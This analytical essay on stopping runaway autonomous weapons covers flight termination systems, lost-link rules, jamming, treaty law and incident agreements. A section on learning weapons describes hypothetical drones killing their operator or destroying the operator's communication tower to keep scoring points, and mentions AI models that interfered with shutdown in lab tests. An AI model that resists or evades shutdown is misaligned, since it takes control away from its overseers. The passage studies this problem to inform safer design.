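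If a runaway weapon is about to cross the border, its owner can warn the neighbour and ask it to shoot the weapon down, an option that owners may overlook. The owner loses only a drone, which states seem to tolerate fairly well, and no fighter has to approach the border. When Estonia destroyed a probably Ukrainian drone in 2026, the incident ended in an apology rather than a quarrel, though the two states were friends. A hostile neighbour might prefer to capture the drone, and an owner with secrets aboard would probably rather risk shooting it down itself.

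## Shutdown systems built into the weapon

If a weapon could reliably end its own flight before the border, its owner would not need a fighter or the neighbour's help to stop it, and radar crews on the other side would see no missile. Test ranges already use equipment that does this, because a stray missile could hit a town. In a war, unlike in a test, an enemy would try to block the shutdown order or send a false one.

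### How a test range ends a flight

The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), known as RCC 319, contains the main American rules for flight termination systems. The big military test ranges, NASA and other agencies wrote it together.

The range's safety staff control the console that sends the order, and the team testing the weapon may not activate the system without their approval. This is sensible because people who have spent years working on a missile may want to delay the order by a few seconds.

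A separate receiver on board picks up the order. The signal must be at least 12 decibels stronger than the receiver needs (about 16 times the power) in 95% of directions around the vehicle, so that a tumbling missile can still receive it. The receiver must also get a valid "arm" command before it will accept "terminate", so a stray signal is less likely to end a good flight.

The shutdown system has dedicated batteries, so it still works if the vehicle's main power supply fails. The rules forbid fuses that could cut off the system during an accident, because that could leave the vehicle flying.

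The receiver sends the signal straight to the devices that end the flight, bypassing the vehicle's guidance computer. On a solid-fuel rocket, explosives may split the motor casing so that the motor loses pressure and thrust, while on an aircraft it may be better to move the control surfaces so that it can no longer glide. Most ranges accept a delay of up to a quarter of a second between the command and the result.

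Termination must be irrevocable once started, and the debris must not endanger any protected area. A missile fired from a fighter guarantees neither. If the leaked account of the 2009 Reaper is right, that drone could still glide and steer after a Sidewinder destroyed its engine.

Under the rules, no single failure may disable the system, so most vehicles carry two complete sets, with separate batteries and cables, mounted as far apart as possible. Remotely piloted aircraft with an autopilot, however, may carry one independent set and use the ordinary control link as the backup, provided that the link cannot override the independent set.

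The Range Commanders Council requires a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 (no more than one failure in 1,000) with 95% confidence. Proving this by testing alone would take about 3,000 successful terminations in a row. No one destroys that many missiles for testing, so the ranges accept the requirement as met if the design follows the rules, the components pass their tests and the complete system passes its checks before flight. The figure is therefore a well-founded engineering estimate rather than a measured failure rate, and it applies to conditions that the engineers foresaw.

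### Systems that decide on board

Some systems end the flight without an order. The simplest is a fail-safe timer, which starts when the command signal is lost and ends the flight if the signal doesn't return in time. A similar circuit ends the flight if the battery voltage drops too far, while there is still enough power to do so.

A faulty receiver could destroy a working vehicle this way. Engineers can therefore connect the two receivers so that neither acts on a lost signal while the other is still receiving one. This protects against one broken receiver, but not against a jammer that blocks both.

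An autonomous flight termination system tracks the vehicle's position and speed, compares them with limits that engineers stored before launch, and ends the flight if the vehicle breaks them. It needs at least two independent sources of tracking data, such as satellite navigation and inertial sensors, which work out a position from the vehicle's own movements. Neither may drop out for more than three seconds. The system may replace the radio command only if the range approves this for the particular mission and vehicle.

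The software has to determine whether the vehicle is still inside its limits, which is a much narrower task than choosing targets. Engineers can test it thoroughly with simulated flights. Even so, the Council requires independent reviewers to check the code, and developers must show what happens if a single bit of memory changes or the processor starts reading from the wrong place.

### Limits of place and time, disarming and self-destruction

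A geographic limit has to lie some way inside the real border. For example, a drone might be flying at 80 metres a second, 3,000 metres up. If the tracking data drop out for three seconds and termination takes another quarter of a second, the drone travels 260 metres before it starts to fall. It then falls for about 25 seconds and, ignoring air resistance, travels up to another 2,000 metres horizontally. The limit should therefore be at least 2.3 kilometres from the border, plus a margin for wind and position errors.

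That margin is useless if the drone is navigating by false satellite signals, as Ukrainian drones near the Baltic may have done. Inertial sensors are immune to false radio signals, but their errors grow with time. If the two sources give different positions, the software can detect a problem without identifying which source is wrong.

A time limit is cruder and harder to fool. An onboard clock works without a radio link or position data. The limit also caps distance, because a drone flying five kilometres a minute with eight minutes left can't go further than 40 kilometres. In the border case, a timer that ended the flight after nine minutes would stop the drone short of the border even if its navigation had failed completely. A short limit would also have stopped the drone launched an hour before a ceasefire. International law already requires some mines to disable themselves after a set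 time.

A timer also ends missions that are going well, so commanders will want a long limit. That may still let the drone reach the border.

When the weapon reaches a limit, it can disarm or destroy itself. Disarming is milder and suits doubtful cases because operators may be able to reverse it. A disarmed drone can no longer attack, but it still has its weight, fuel and explosives. The disarming mechanism can also fail. Many of the rockets that missed the Hellcat at Palmdale in 1956 evidently did not disarm themselves as they slowed down.

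Unlike disarming, self-destruction can keep an enemy from recovering the weapon's sensors and codes. But it scatters debris, and it requires an explosive charge near the people who load and repair the weapon. The Range Commanders Council therefore requires at least three separate barriers against accidental firing while crews handle a vehicle with a hazardous autonomous termination system. A fleet of combat drones would need similar precautions at every airfield, which is one reason a force might leave out the charge and rely on a fighter to shoot down a malfunctioning drone.

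### Why stopping is safe for some vehicles and dangerous for others

A shutdown rule must specify what the vehicle should do instead of continuing. UNIDIR warns that no technology is fail-safe, and even the least harmful state depends on where the vehicle is.

A ground robot that has stopped and disarmed may block a road or fall into enemy hands, but it won't run anyone over. A fixed-wing aircraft needs somewhere to land or an empty place to crash. A small multirotor drone can hover or come straight down, but only while its battery lasts. An automated gun should stop firing and turning, which the gun at Lohatla failed to do.

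Two accidents during US Navy tests in California in the summer of 2025 show that a boat is harder to stop than a robot, even though it floats without power. In July, an autonomous drone boat stalled unexpectedly. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, a second drone boat hit its side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water, as Reuters reported in August from videos of the crash. Two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, had built the boats. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the first boat as adrift and the second as approaching at high speed.

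The other accident happened on 23 June, when a support boat was towing a BlackSea drone boat. The drone boat suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers got him out and he declined medical attention. DefenseScoop, which first reported the accident, said it happened in Channel Islands Harbor and that the Navy ended the test early.

The causes are poorly documented. One unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures and human error, including failed communication between the boats' own systems and the separate autonomy software. This account is plausible, but the Navy and both companies declined to comment. The Pentagon paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software, but did not say whether that software had played any part.

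Both accidents are relevant to shutdown systems, although the boats weren't choosing targets. In July the stopped boat became an obstacle, and the second boat either didn't detect it or failed to avoid it. In June the danger came from a boat that people were treating as inactive. A shutdown should therefore physically disconnect the engine, so that a later software error can't restart it.

A stationary boat can be dangerous even when everything on board works. On 10 August 2024, a small uncrewed research boat was holding its position on Lake Erie for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a US government agency. Its software brought it back whenever it drifted more than 150 feet from a set point. A 45-foot pleasure boat ran into it at about 20 knots, and the impact threw the man at the helm to the deck, slightly injuring him.

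The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* reports that the research boat's hull rose only a foot above the water, in three-foot waves. Its pilot was working from home with the boat's navigation cameras off. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the other boat's operator could not easily have seen the research boat. Boating Industry's *NTSB Calls for Stronger Safety Standards for Uncrewed Surface Vessels* (2026) adds that the board judged passive monitoring from shore insufficient in such busy water.

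A stopped drone boat therefore needs lights, a position signal and someone watching it. A navy might not want any of these on an armed boat near an enemy, because anything that makes the boat visible to fishermen could also help the enemy target it. If the boat can still steer, it may be safer for it to leave the shipping lane slowly before stopping.

### Two safeguards that fail together

Designers usually answer doubts about one shutdown device by adding another. If two safeguards each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both will fail in one case in 10,000.

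Now suppose that a tenth of each device's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a flat battery or the same software error. This shared cause occurs in 0.1% of cases. Each device also fails independently in 0.9% of cases, so two independent failures coincide in 0.9% of 0.9%, or 0.0081%. In total, both devices fail in about 0.108% of cases, or roughly one in 900. That is about eleven times as often as if all their failures were independent, and nearly all of the risk comes from the shared cause.

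A third safeguard hardly helps if the same cause disables it too:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two safeguards all fail | Three safeguards all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | 1 in 200 |

If the two existing devices share a tenth of their failures, making them less alike is much better than adding a third of the same kind. A radio command, a mechanical clock and a fighter aircraft have little in common, whereas two copies of one program on identical computers would probably make the same mistake about the border.

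The shared fraction is also hard to measure. If a pair fails together once in 925 attempts, 500 trials will more likely than not include no joint failure, and the engineers could easily conclude that the two devices fail independently. The test-range rules therefore focus on the design. They ban designs in which a single fault could stop both sets of equipment, and they suggest a separate circuit that ends the flight if the main processors stop working.

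An enemy can use jamming to make several receivers fail at once. The usual termination frequencies on American ranges, 421, 425 and 428 megahertz, are so close together that one jammer could plausibly block them all. Two receivers on different frequencies would then be little better than one.

### What the weapon should do when the link drops

On a test range, ending the flight when the link drops is usually right, because a lost signal there probably means a fault, the ground below is empty, and the team has accepted that it may lose a working missile. In a war, the same rule would let an enemy destroy every drone within range of a jammer by blocking its signal.

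The alternatives have their own costs:

| Rule when the link drops | Effect on a faulty drone | Effect on a healthy drone under jamming |
|---|---|---|
| End the flight after a set time | Stops it, if the termination system works | The enemy destroys it with a radio signal |
| Disarm and fly to a fallback point | Prevents attacks, but the drone may still stray | The mission fails, but the drone may survive |
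| Continue the mission | It may attack the wrong targets until it runs out of munitions or fuel | The mission goes on without supervision |

A shorter timer limits how far a faulty drone can fly, but makes it easier for the enemy to destroy the drone by jamming it. A drone flying at 300 kilometres an hour with a one-minute timer can travel only five kilometres without control, but one minute of jamming destroys it. With a 20-minute timer, the enemy has to jam it for 20 minutes, which is much harder, but a faulty drone could fly 100 kilometres in that time.

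Whether a drone should be programmed to end its flight when it loses its link depends on why links are failing at the time. For example, if a drone is worth 10 and a faulty one that nobody stops does harm worth 200, terminating every drone that loses its link is worthwhile when more than one in 20 of them is faulty. On a quiet day, ten drones lose contact and two are faulty, so terminating all ten destroys drones worth 100 and prevents harm worth 400. If a jammer then cuts off another 90 healthy drones, terminating all 100 destroys drones worth 1,000 and still prevents only 400 in harm. In this example, a rule based on peacetime flights would be the wrong one for wartime.

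The middle rule is often the best compromise because it treats flying and attacking separately. The weapon's permission to attack could expire after a few minutes unless its operators renew it. If jammed, the weapon would lose that permission but could still fly home. The Reaper didn't follow its procedure for flying home in 2009, so the rule should have a geographic or time limit as a backup. Friendly air defence crews also need to know where the fallback point is, or the drone may end up like the Switchblade near Lyman.

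A force that expects constant jamming will dislike even this compromise, because its drones would repeatedly lose their link, disarm and fly home. Jamming is one of the main reasons to build weapons that can attack without a link.

### An off-switch that the enemy can use

A remote off-switch makes the owner less dependent on preset rules, but an enemy who learns the shutdown code can also use it to bring the drone down. An enemy who gains access to the ground station may not even need the code. Encryption and frequent code changes make such attacks harder, but they also create new ways for a genuine order to fail, for example if a crew has loaded an out-of-date code.

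How the owner distributes the codes affects the worst case more than the average loss. If an enemy has a 1% chance each year of obtaining any given code, an owner whose 100 drones all share one code has a 1% chance each year of losing all of them. If each drone has its own code and the thefts are unrelated, the owner still loses one drone a year on average, but losing the whole fleet is practically impossible. Separate codes matter most when drones fall into enemy hands, because a captured drone may contain its code.

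However, separate codes make an emergency stop slower. If twenty drones share a software fault and start attacking friendly vehicles, their commander wants one order that stops them all. That is also the order an enemy would most like to steal. The owner could reduce the danger by having the fleet-wide order only disarm the drones and keeping separate codes for destroying them, so that an enemy who stole the order could stop an attack but not destroy the fleet.

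### Drones without a link

Two accounts from 2026 describe drones that attacked with no link to an operator. Both appear in *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, a Homeland Security Newswire commentary by Ayeza Areej, a researcher at a security institute in Islamabad.

In the first, according to a report of 10 June, Ukrainian forces used ten AI-controlled "Terminator" drones to find and attack targets without a person in the loop. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said the drones were cut off from their communications link and then relied on onboard AI to identify and attack targets. They reportedly killed Russian soldiers. Kokhanovskyy may well be right, but a developer has an interest in presenting such weapons as effective, and Areej cites no independent confirmation.

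In the second account, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, in southern Ukraine, in July. It carried an Nvidia chip and cameras but apparently no antenna for contacting an operator, and Ukrainian air-defence commanders concluded that it had guided itself fully autonomously. The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone when it struck, unless the crash destroyed the antenna. It is weaker evidence that the drone chose its victims, because the drone could have used the chip and cameras to reach a place its operators had selected before launch.

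If a weapon has no receiver, its owner can neither regain control nor order a shutdown. A jammer cannot trigger a lost-link rule, and an enemy has no off-switch to misuse. Only preset limits, lack of fuel or destruction from outside can stop the weapon. A clock is especially valuable on such a weapon because it is inexpensive and the launch crew can set it for each flight. Neither account mentions whether the drones had a clock.

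### Whether a learning weapon might resist being stopped

In all the cases so far, a shutdown fails because of a fault, an enemy or a poor rule. A weapon that learns from experience might also learn to avoid being shut down.

The best-known example is a story about a US Air Force simulation that never happened. On 1 June 2023, the Guardian reported that an AI drone had "killed" its operator in the simulation. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, recounts the story as told by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's head of AI testing. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying enemy radar sites, but a human operator sometimes forbade an attack, so the drone killed the operator. When its instructions ruled this out, it destroyed the tower that the operator used to contact it.

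An Air Force spokeswoman denied that any such simulation had taken place. Hamilton then corrected himself and said he had been describing a thought experiment, though he still called the outcome plausible. The story is therefore not evidence of how any real drone has behaved.

A simple example shows the reasoning behind it. Suppose the drone gets one point for each radar site it destroys. It finds ten sites, and the operator forbids attacks on three of them. The drone scores seven if it obeys and ten if it silences the operator. A large penalty for killing the operator would deter this, but the drone could still gain the same three points by destroying the tower. The designers could instead award a point for every attack the operator forbids, so that the drone would score ten whether or not it obeyed. But a forbidden attack would then be an easy point, and the drone might start proposing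 bad targets in order to have them refused.

Wood argues that if a drone behaved this way in a test, developers should correct the design rather than abandon it, because tests exist to find such faults. That is reasonable if the tests can find them. The fault would appear only if the drone had learned, or could infer, that the operator was reducing its score, and a short trial might end before that happened.

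Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the University of Oxford studied a milder version of the problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They asked how to interrupt a learning system repeatedly without teaching it to avoid interruptions. They called a system safely interruptible if it eventually learns to behave as though the interruptions would never happen.

An invented training exercise shows the difficulty. A drone scores 10 points for searching a northern valley and 6 for searching a southern one. Half the time, its operators have to recall it from the north because of other aircraft, and it scores nothing. It therefore averages 5 points in the north, so it learns to go south. Although nobody intended this, the drone has in effect learned to avoid the place where people stop it.

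Whether this happens depends on the learning method. Orseau and Armstrong showed that one common method, Q-learning, is safely interruptible under suitable conditions. It estimates an action's value as if the best available action will follow, even when an operator forces a different one, so interruptions don't lower the estimate. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action that actually follows, so interruptions affect its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong showed how to modify Sarsa to make it safely interruptible.

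The result is a useful mathematical guarantee, but it covers only what a system learns in the long run, and a weapon may have to obey long before then. It also gives the system no reason to protect its off-switch. A safely interruptible drone may still fly behind a mountain, where it can't receive orders, if that would be its best route without interruptions.

Researchers have since found that some AI models interfere with shutdown mechanisms in laboratory tests when this helps them finish a task.

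Weapons that keep learning after deployment would add to the difficulty because, as Areej points out, approval means less once a system has changed since its tests. None of the drones in the two accounts from 2026 is known to have kept learning after deployment.

The best protection is probably the one test ranges already use, a shutdown system with its own receiver and battery and a direct connection to whatever ends the flight. The drone's learning software then cannot switch the system off. It could still learn to block the signal by keeping hills between the drone and the transmitter. Ending the flight whenever the signal is lost would remove the advantage of hiding, but it would also let an enemy bring the drone down by jamming.

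## Rules on weapons that get out of control

Treaties have required some weapons to disable themselves since 1907, long before anyone could send a weapon a shutdown order. Mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 had gone on sinking merchant ships after the peace, and states responded with the eighth Hague Convention, which contains three rules:

- A drifting mine must become harmless within an hour after the people who laid it lose control of it.
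- A moored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose.
- A torpedo must become harmless once it has missed its target.

Unlike the Hague Convention, the 1996 mines protocol sets a maximum failure rate. It belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. If artillery or aircraft scatter anti-personnel mines, no more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup called self-deactivation, in which an essential part, such as the battery, runs out permanently. With both features, at most one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

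If 100 mines out of 1,000 fail to destroy themselves, the backup has to disable 99 of them. This is easier than it sounds for mines that need electricity to go off, because a flat battery may prevent self-destruction but also stops the mine from exploding when someone steps on it. In a drone, however, an electrical fault could disable the shutdown receiver while the engine keeps the drone in the air.

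An army may lay anti-personnel mines without these features only by hand, and only in marked and fenced areas that its soldiers monitor. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires self-destruction or a similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible".

### What carries over to a weapon that moves and picks targets

The mine rules' choice between monitoring a weapon and fitting it with a timer would also suit drones, because a timer works even if nobody has noticed a fault. The other mine rules suit drones less well.

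| | Mine or torpedo | Armed drone |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the shutdown | Time since laying, a broken mooring or a missed target | Time since launch works, but a drone still searching for a target has not missed one |
| The harmless state | Inert in the ground or the water | Disarmed, but still flying or falling |
| Movement in one hour | None, or a short drift | About 300 kilometres at a Reaper's cruising speed |
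| Where a 10% failure rate leaves the failures | In or near the minefield | Anywhere within range, perhaps in another country |

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions offers a closer precedent. It bans most weapons that scatter small bombs, but exempts some whose bombs each find and attack a single target. An exempt weapon must contain fewer than ten bombs, each weighing more than four kilograms and fitted with electronic mechanisms to destroy and deactivate itself. States have therefore accepted a weapon that finds its own target, provided it can disable itself. But such a bomb searches a small area as it falls, whereas an armed drone may search for hours.

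Governments have not always considered a built-in shutdown sufficient. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines whether or not they destroy themselves, so its members evidently thought a mine could do too much harm before it self-destructed. The same objection applies to a drone that attacks the wrong vehicles in its first five minutes.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomous weapons, does not cover mines or unarmed vehicles, so it would not apply to a runaway target drone like the one at Palmdale.

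For the weapons it does cover, the directive has no equivalent of the 30-day limit or the one-in-1,000 failure rate. It requires developers to reduce the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's aims. Its rule on breaking off attacks that exceed the intended time or area does not require the weapon to land, crash or destroy itself. The drone in the border case could comply by holding its fire, even if it still crossed the border.

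The directive has stronger rules for faults that a whole fleet shares. Before a new autonomous weapon enters service, three senior officials must verify that someone will monitor it for changes in its surroundings, data and use that could cause failures. Tests must also show that programmers can quickly correct unintended behaviour. If one drone in a fleet of twenty attacks a friendly truck, a quick correction could save the other nineteen, provided somebody finds the flaw and the drones can receive new software. The Department of Defense also requires new tests after software changes, to check that the changes have not weakened critical safety features.

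Some weapons can skip the senior review. One exemption covers supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire at objects rather than people. Patriot batteries, which killed three allied airmen in 2003, do this kind of work. The exemption is defensible because such weapons usually have a crew beside them and still need ordinary tests and a legal review, but the Patriot batteries also had crews, who approved at least one of the fatal shots. Another exemption covers supervised weapons that protect drones, and might include the self-defending drones that Scharre worries about. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review if the military need is urgent.

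Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive "an inadequate response" to the risks of autonomous weapons. The directive offers little guidance on stopping a weapon that is already out of control, because most of its provisions concern design, testing and approval.

### Whether the directive is still in force

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The Pentagon must now also review the directive every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, points out that American policy on autonomous weapons had never had a fixed revision cycle. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the update should ensure that these weapons operate within the chain of command.

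No new version seems to have appeared publicly by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. But the Pentagon can change its policies quietly, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April.

Senator Ruben Gallego asked the defense secretary in June how a rushed update would prevent friendly fire. Gallego (2026) also warned that if an American weapon killed people in an allied country, that country might close its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy could therefore gain more from making a weapon malfunction than from destroying it. Gallego gives no example of this, but the reasoning is sound, and it is another reason not to blame a technical fault before investigators have ruled out interference.

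Congress may write its own rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, a first step that does not make them law.

### The targeting doctrine and the watchdog's findings

The April doctrine sets out how American forces choose what to attack. Bloomberg obtained the unpublished text, and its account appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. According to the doctrine, a human currently initiates each action, but future systems are expected to include "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and the speed of war may require completely autonomous ones. Asked about this, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets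 by itself. The two statements can both be true because the official was describing current practice, while the doctrine's statements about AI initiating actions concern the future.

Under the doctrine, commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war whatever automated tools they use. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI, and an appendix notes that automation does not replace "human thinking or proactive communications". A military laser shot down the border patrol drone in Texas because that kind of communication was lacking.

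If people are going to monitor weapons rather than start each action, the monitoring has to work. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different Pentagon AI project. An NPR report in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives the main results:

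- Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment.
- Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI.
- Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.

These numbers are weak evidence about autonomous weapons in particular. The sample covered ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of them at an early stage, and included several kinds of tools, such as software for processing surveillance. An answer of "don't know" also doesn't mean "no." The principles come from a 2021 memo that officials don't have to follow, while the monitoring requirement in Directive 3000.09 is binding policy.

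More worryingly, by February 2026 the Pentagon's responsible AI division had filled only three of the ten posts approved in 2023, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon agreed to address the shortage but had not done so by 22 October.

The number of drones will probably grow quickly. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new four-star headquarters for drones and robots is due to begin work by 1 October 2027. Its mission is to build large numbers of cheap uncrewed weapons quickly. If it succeeds, even a low failure rate will produce more stray weapons than American commanders have dealt with so far.

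### The duty to stop an attack

The main legal duty to stop a weapon comes from the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the expected civilian harm is excessive. The United States has not joined the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, considers the duty binding on all states by custom. The ICRC's version of the rule requires each side to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend such an attack.

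If the crew of an autonomous drone see on their screen that it is diving at a bus, they must order it to stop. If that fails, it is unclear whether the law requires anyone to shoot the drone down. But the duty to do "everything feasible" is broad, and it probably does not allow a commander with a fighter in range and empty ground below the drone to let the attack continue.

The duty begins only when the mistake becomes apparent, and a mistake by a weapon that keeps radio silence may go unnoticed. The duty also protects civilians, not soldiers, so it does not require a commander to stop a drone that is attacking his own trucks, though he would have good reason to.

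The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence "against the adversary". Read literally, this excludes a missile fired at one's own drone, so the detailed precautions required for attacks may not apply. The commander must still consider civilians in the village underneath, because the protocol requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. Outside an armed conflict, as at Palmdale or in Texas, the law of war does not apply, and domestic law governs what the military may shoot at.

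### Who may order the destruction

Neither Directive 3000.09 nor any general treaty specifies which officer may order the destruction of a force's own equipment. American military law makes it a crime to destroy military property "without proper authority" but does not specify who has that authority. In practice, armies have long left this decision to commanders.

American rules of engagement give unit commanders the right and the obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or hostile intent. A malfunctioning gun has no intent, but it would be absurd to make soldiers wait for a legal opinion while it fired at them. Acting in self-defense is riskier when it is unclear whether the weapon is a threat. In 2003, an F-16 pilot fired on a friendly Patriot radar because he believed he was defending himself.

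In the border case, there is time for an order, but someone has to approve the fighter's launch within four minutes. If only a minister can approve it and he is asleep, that time may run out before anyone makes a decision. A force should therefore settle before each flight who can order the shot and who takes over if that officer does not answer.

In a September 2026 memo, the American defense secretary told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone weapons, and called for legal reviews of such weapons within ten days. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memo does not change the rules on when to fire. Still, more units will have weapons that can bring down a drone, including a friendly one.

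It is also uncertain who would be responsible for a wrong attack by an autonomous weapon. Tan notes that if a drone swarm is hunting tanks that have scattered, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for what the swarm then did. A criminal court would usually ask what that commander knew or intended. The state's responsibility is separate and generally requires neither knowledge nor intent.

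### Whether a state can plead force majeure

The Chicago Convention on civil aviation (1944) bars military aircraft from entering another country's airspace without permission, and it makes no exception for aircraft that stray off course. A stray military drone therefore puts its owner in breach unless the owner has a legal excuse.

The most obvious excuse is force majeure. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, defined it in its articles on state responsibility (2001), which are not a treaty but carry great weight in court. The state must show all of the following:

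1. An irresistible force or an unforeseen event occurred.
2. It was beyond the state's control.
3. It made compliance materially impossible, and not merely difficult or expensive.
4. The state's own conduct did not cause the situation, and the state had not accepted the risk of it.

The Commission's standard example is a storm that blows an aircraft across a border. A software error is much harder to excuse, because the state bought, tested and launched the weapon, and the Commission excludes situations that result from a state's own neglect. Careful testing would help the state's case, but a court might still find that the state accepted the risk of failure by launching an armed machine near a border.

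Ukraine could plead force majeure, arguing that Russian jamming pushed its drones into the Baltic states and that it could not prevent this. That argument would have been fairly good for the first drone. It gets weaker with each one, because jamming that happens every week is not unforeseen, and Ukraine can choose routes further from the border. However, the International Law Commission says that merely contributing to the situation does not rule out the plea. If Russia deliberately steered a drone into Estonia, Russia would be responsible, whoever had built the drone.

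Whether a state could have destroyed the weapon also affects which defence it can plead. If it has a fighter beside its runaway drone over empty mountains, it can't easily claim that keeping the drone out of the neighbour's airspace was impossible. If the ground below is full of villages, shooting the drone down could kill people but is still possible, so force majeure is a poor fit there too. The state would have to plead necessity instead, showing that crossing the border was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, and that it did not seriously harm an essential interest of the neighbour.

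Even if its plea succeeds, a state may still have to compensate others, because the Commission's articles leave that question open. Space law is simpler. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a satellite is liable for any damage it does on the ground, without proof of fault. With a similar rule for armed drones, victims would not have to argue about what caused an accident, and owners would have a financial reason to prevent one. Governments that use many drones would probably oppose it.

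### The outcome in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty to which the 1996 mines protocol belongs. The convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026 gave a group of government experts two more years to develop an instrument on these weapons. The experts will also recommend what legal force it should have. It could be a binding protocol like the one on mines.

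According to Anews, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged its limits. The UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty, which 163 states had urged in a UN committee the month before. Both reactions are fair because the experts now have to produce a text, but a few states can keep it from becoming binding, since the convention works by consensus.

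The experts' agreed 2023 report already says states should limit how long, where and on what scale such weapons operate. A preset timer or geographic limit would be an obvious way to do this, but the report leaves the method to each state.

The main governments and the ICRC came to these talks with very different positions:

- **The United States** has preferred voluntary good practices to a new treaty. In a 2018 working paper it listed self-destruction, self-deactivation and self-neutralisation among the ways in which autonomy can protect civilians, so it has no objection in principle to the technology.
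- **Russia** has argued that existing law is sufficient.
- **China** proposed in 2022 to ban only "unacceptable" weapons. One of their features would be that nobody can stop them once they have started. The others include killing indiscriminately and learning beyond human expectations.
- **The ICRC** wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest.

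China's proposed ban comes closest to a rule about runaway weapons, but it is very narrow. A state could avoid the ban by fitting an off-switch, even one that stops working as soon as an enemy jams the link. A better rule would require the weapon to stop on its own after a set time and state how often that mechanism may fail, as the mines protocol does. States would then have to agree on a maximum failure rate and a way to test it, which is much harder for software than for a battery.

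### An agreement on incidents

States could agree on how to handle a stray weapon without agreeing on which weapons to ban. The usual model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972 after years of dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. They must signal their intentions when operating close together, and each side gives several days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft. Naval officers from both countries meet every year to review incidents. The agreement does not limit either side's number of ships or weapons, which made it much easier to sign.

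Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" on this model in *AI and International Stability* (2021). Two lesser-known agreements between the same powers are at least as relevant:

- The nuclear accidents agreement of 1971 requires each side to notify the other immediately of an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war. The owner must also make every effort to "render harmless or destroy such weapon without its causing damage".
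- The agreement on dangerous military activities of 1989 covers troops and equipment that enter the other side's territory unintentionally or through force majeure. It also covers harmful interference with command networks.

The 1971 agreement imposes almost exactly the duty needed for a runaway drone, but only for nuclear weapons. A version for autonomous weapons could require the owner to report the drone's position, course and weapons within minutes, and to say whether it intended to shoot the drone down. It could also let the owner ask the neighbouring state to destroy the drone, and ban retaliation for a short period while the two sides talked.

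The comparison with 1972 has weaknesses. A captain can decide not to aim a gun at a passing ship, and knows that the other side may complain about him at the next meeting. A malfunctioning weapon is by definition not doing what its owner intended, so promises about how it will behave are of little use, and the useful promises are about what people will do after it malfunctions.

Those promises are hard to check. An inspector can count missile launchers, but can't tell from the outside whether a drone chose its own target or whether its owner really lost control of it. Because owners can fake malfunctions, an honest owner might have to hand over flight data or software it wants to keep secret to prove a real one, and it will probably refuse.

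Giving notice days in advance, as in 1972, works for a missile test but not for a drone that leaves its route at night. Duty officers would need a direct line to the other side and permission to use it without asking their capitals first. But many governments would hesitate to let a colonel tell a rival that an armed drone was out of control.

An agreement between two rivals may also leave out the states that matter most. In the Baltic incidents, Ukraine launched the drones, Russia jammed them, and Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had to deal with them. Russia would have had to join any agreement that covered the jamming, but it was using the incidents to threaten Latvia.
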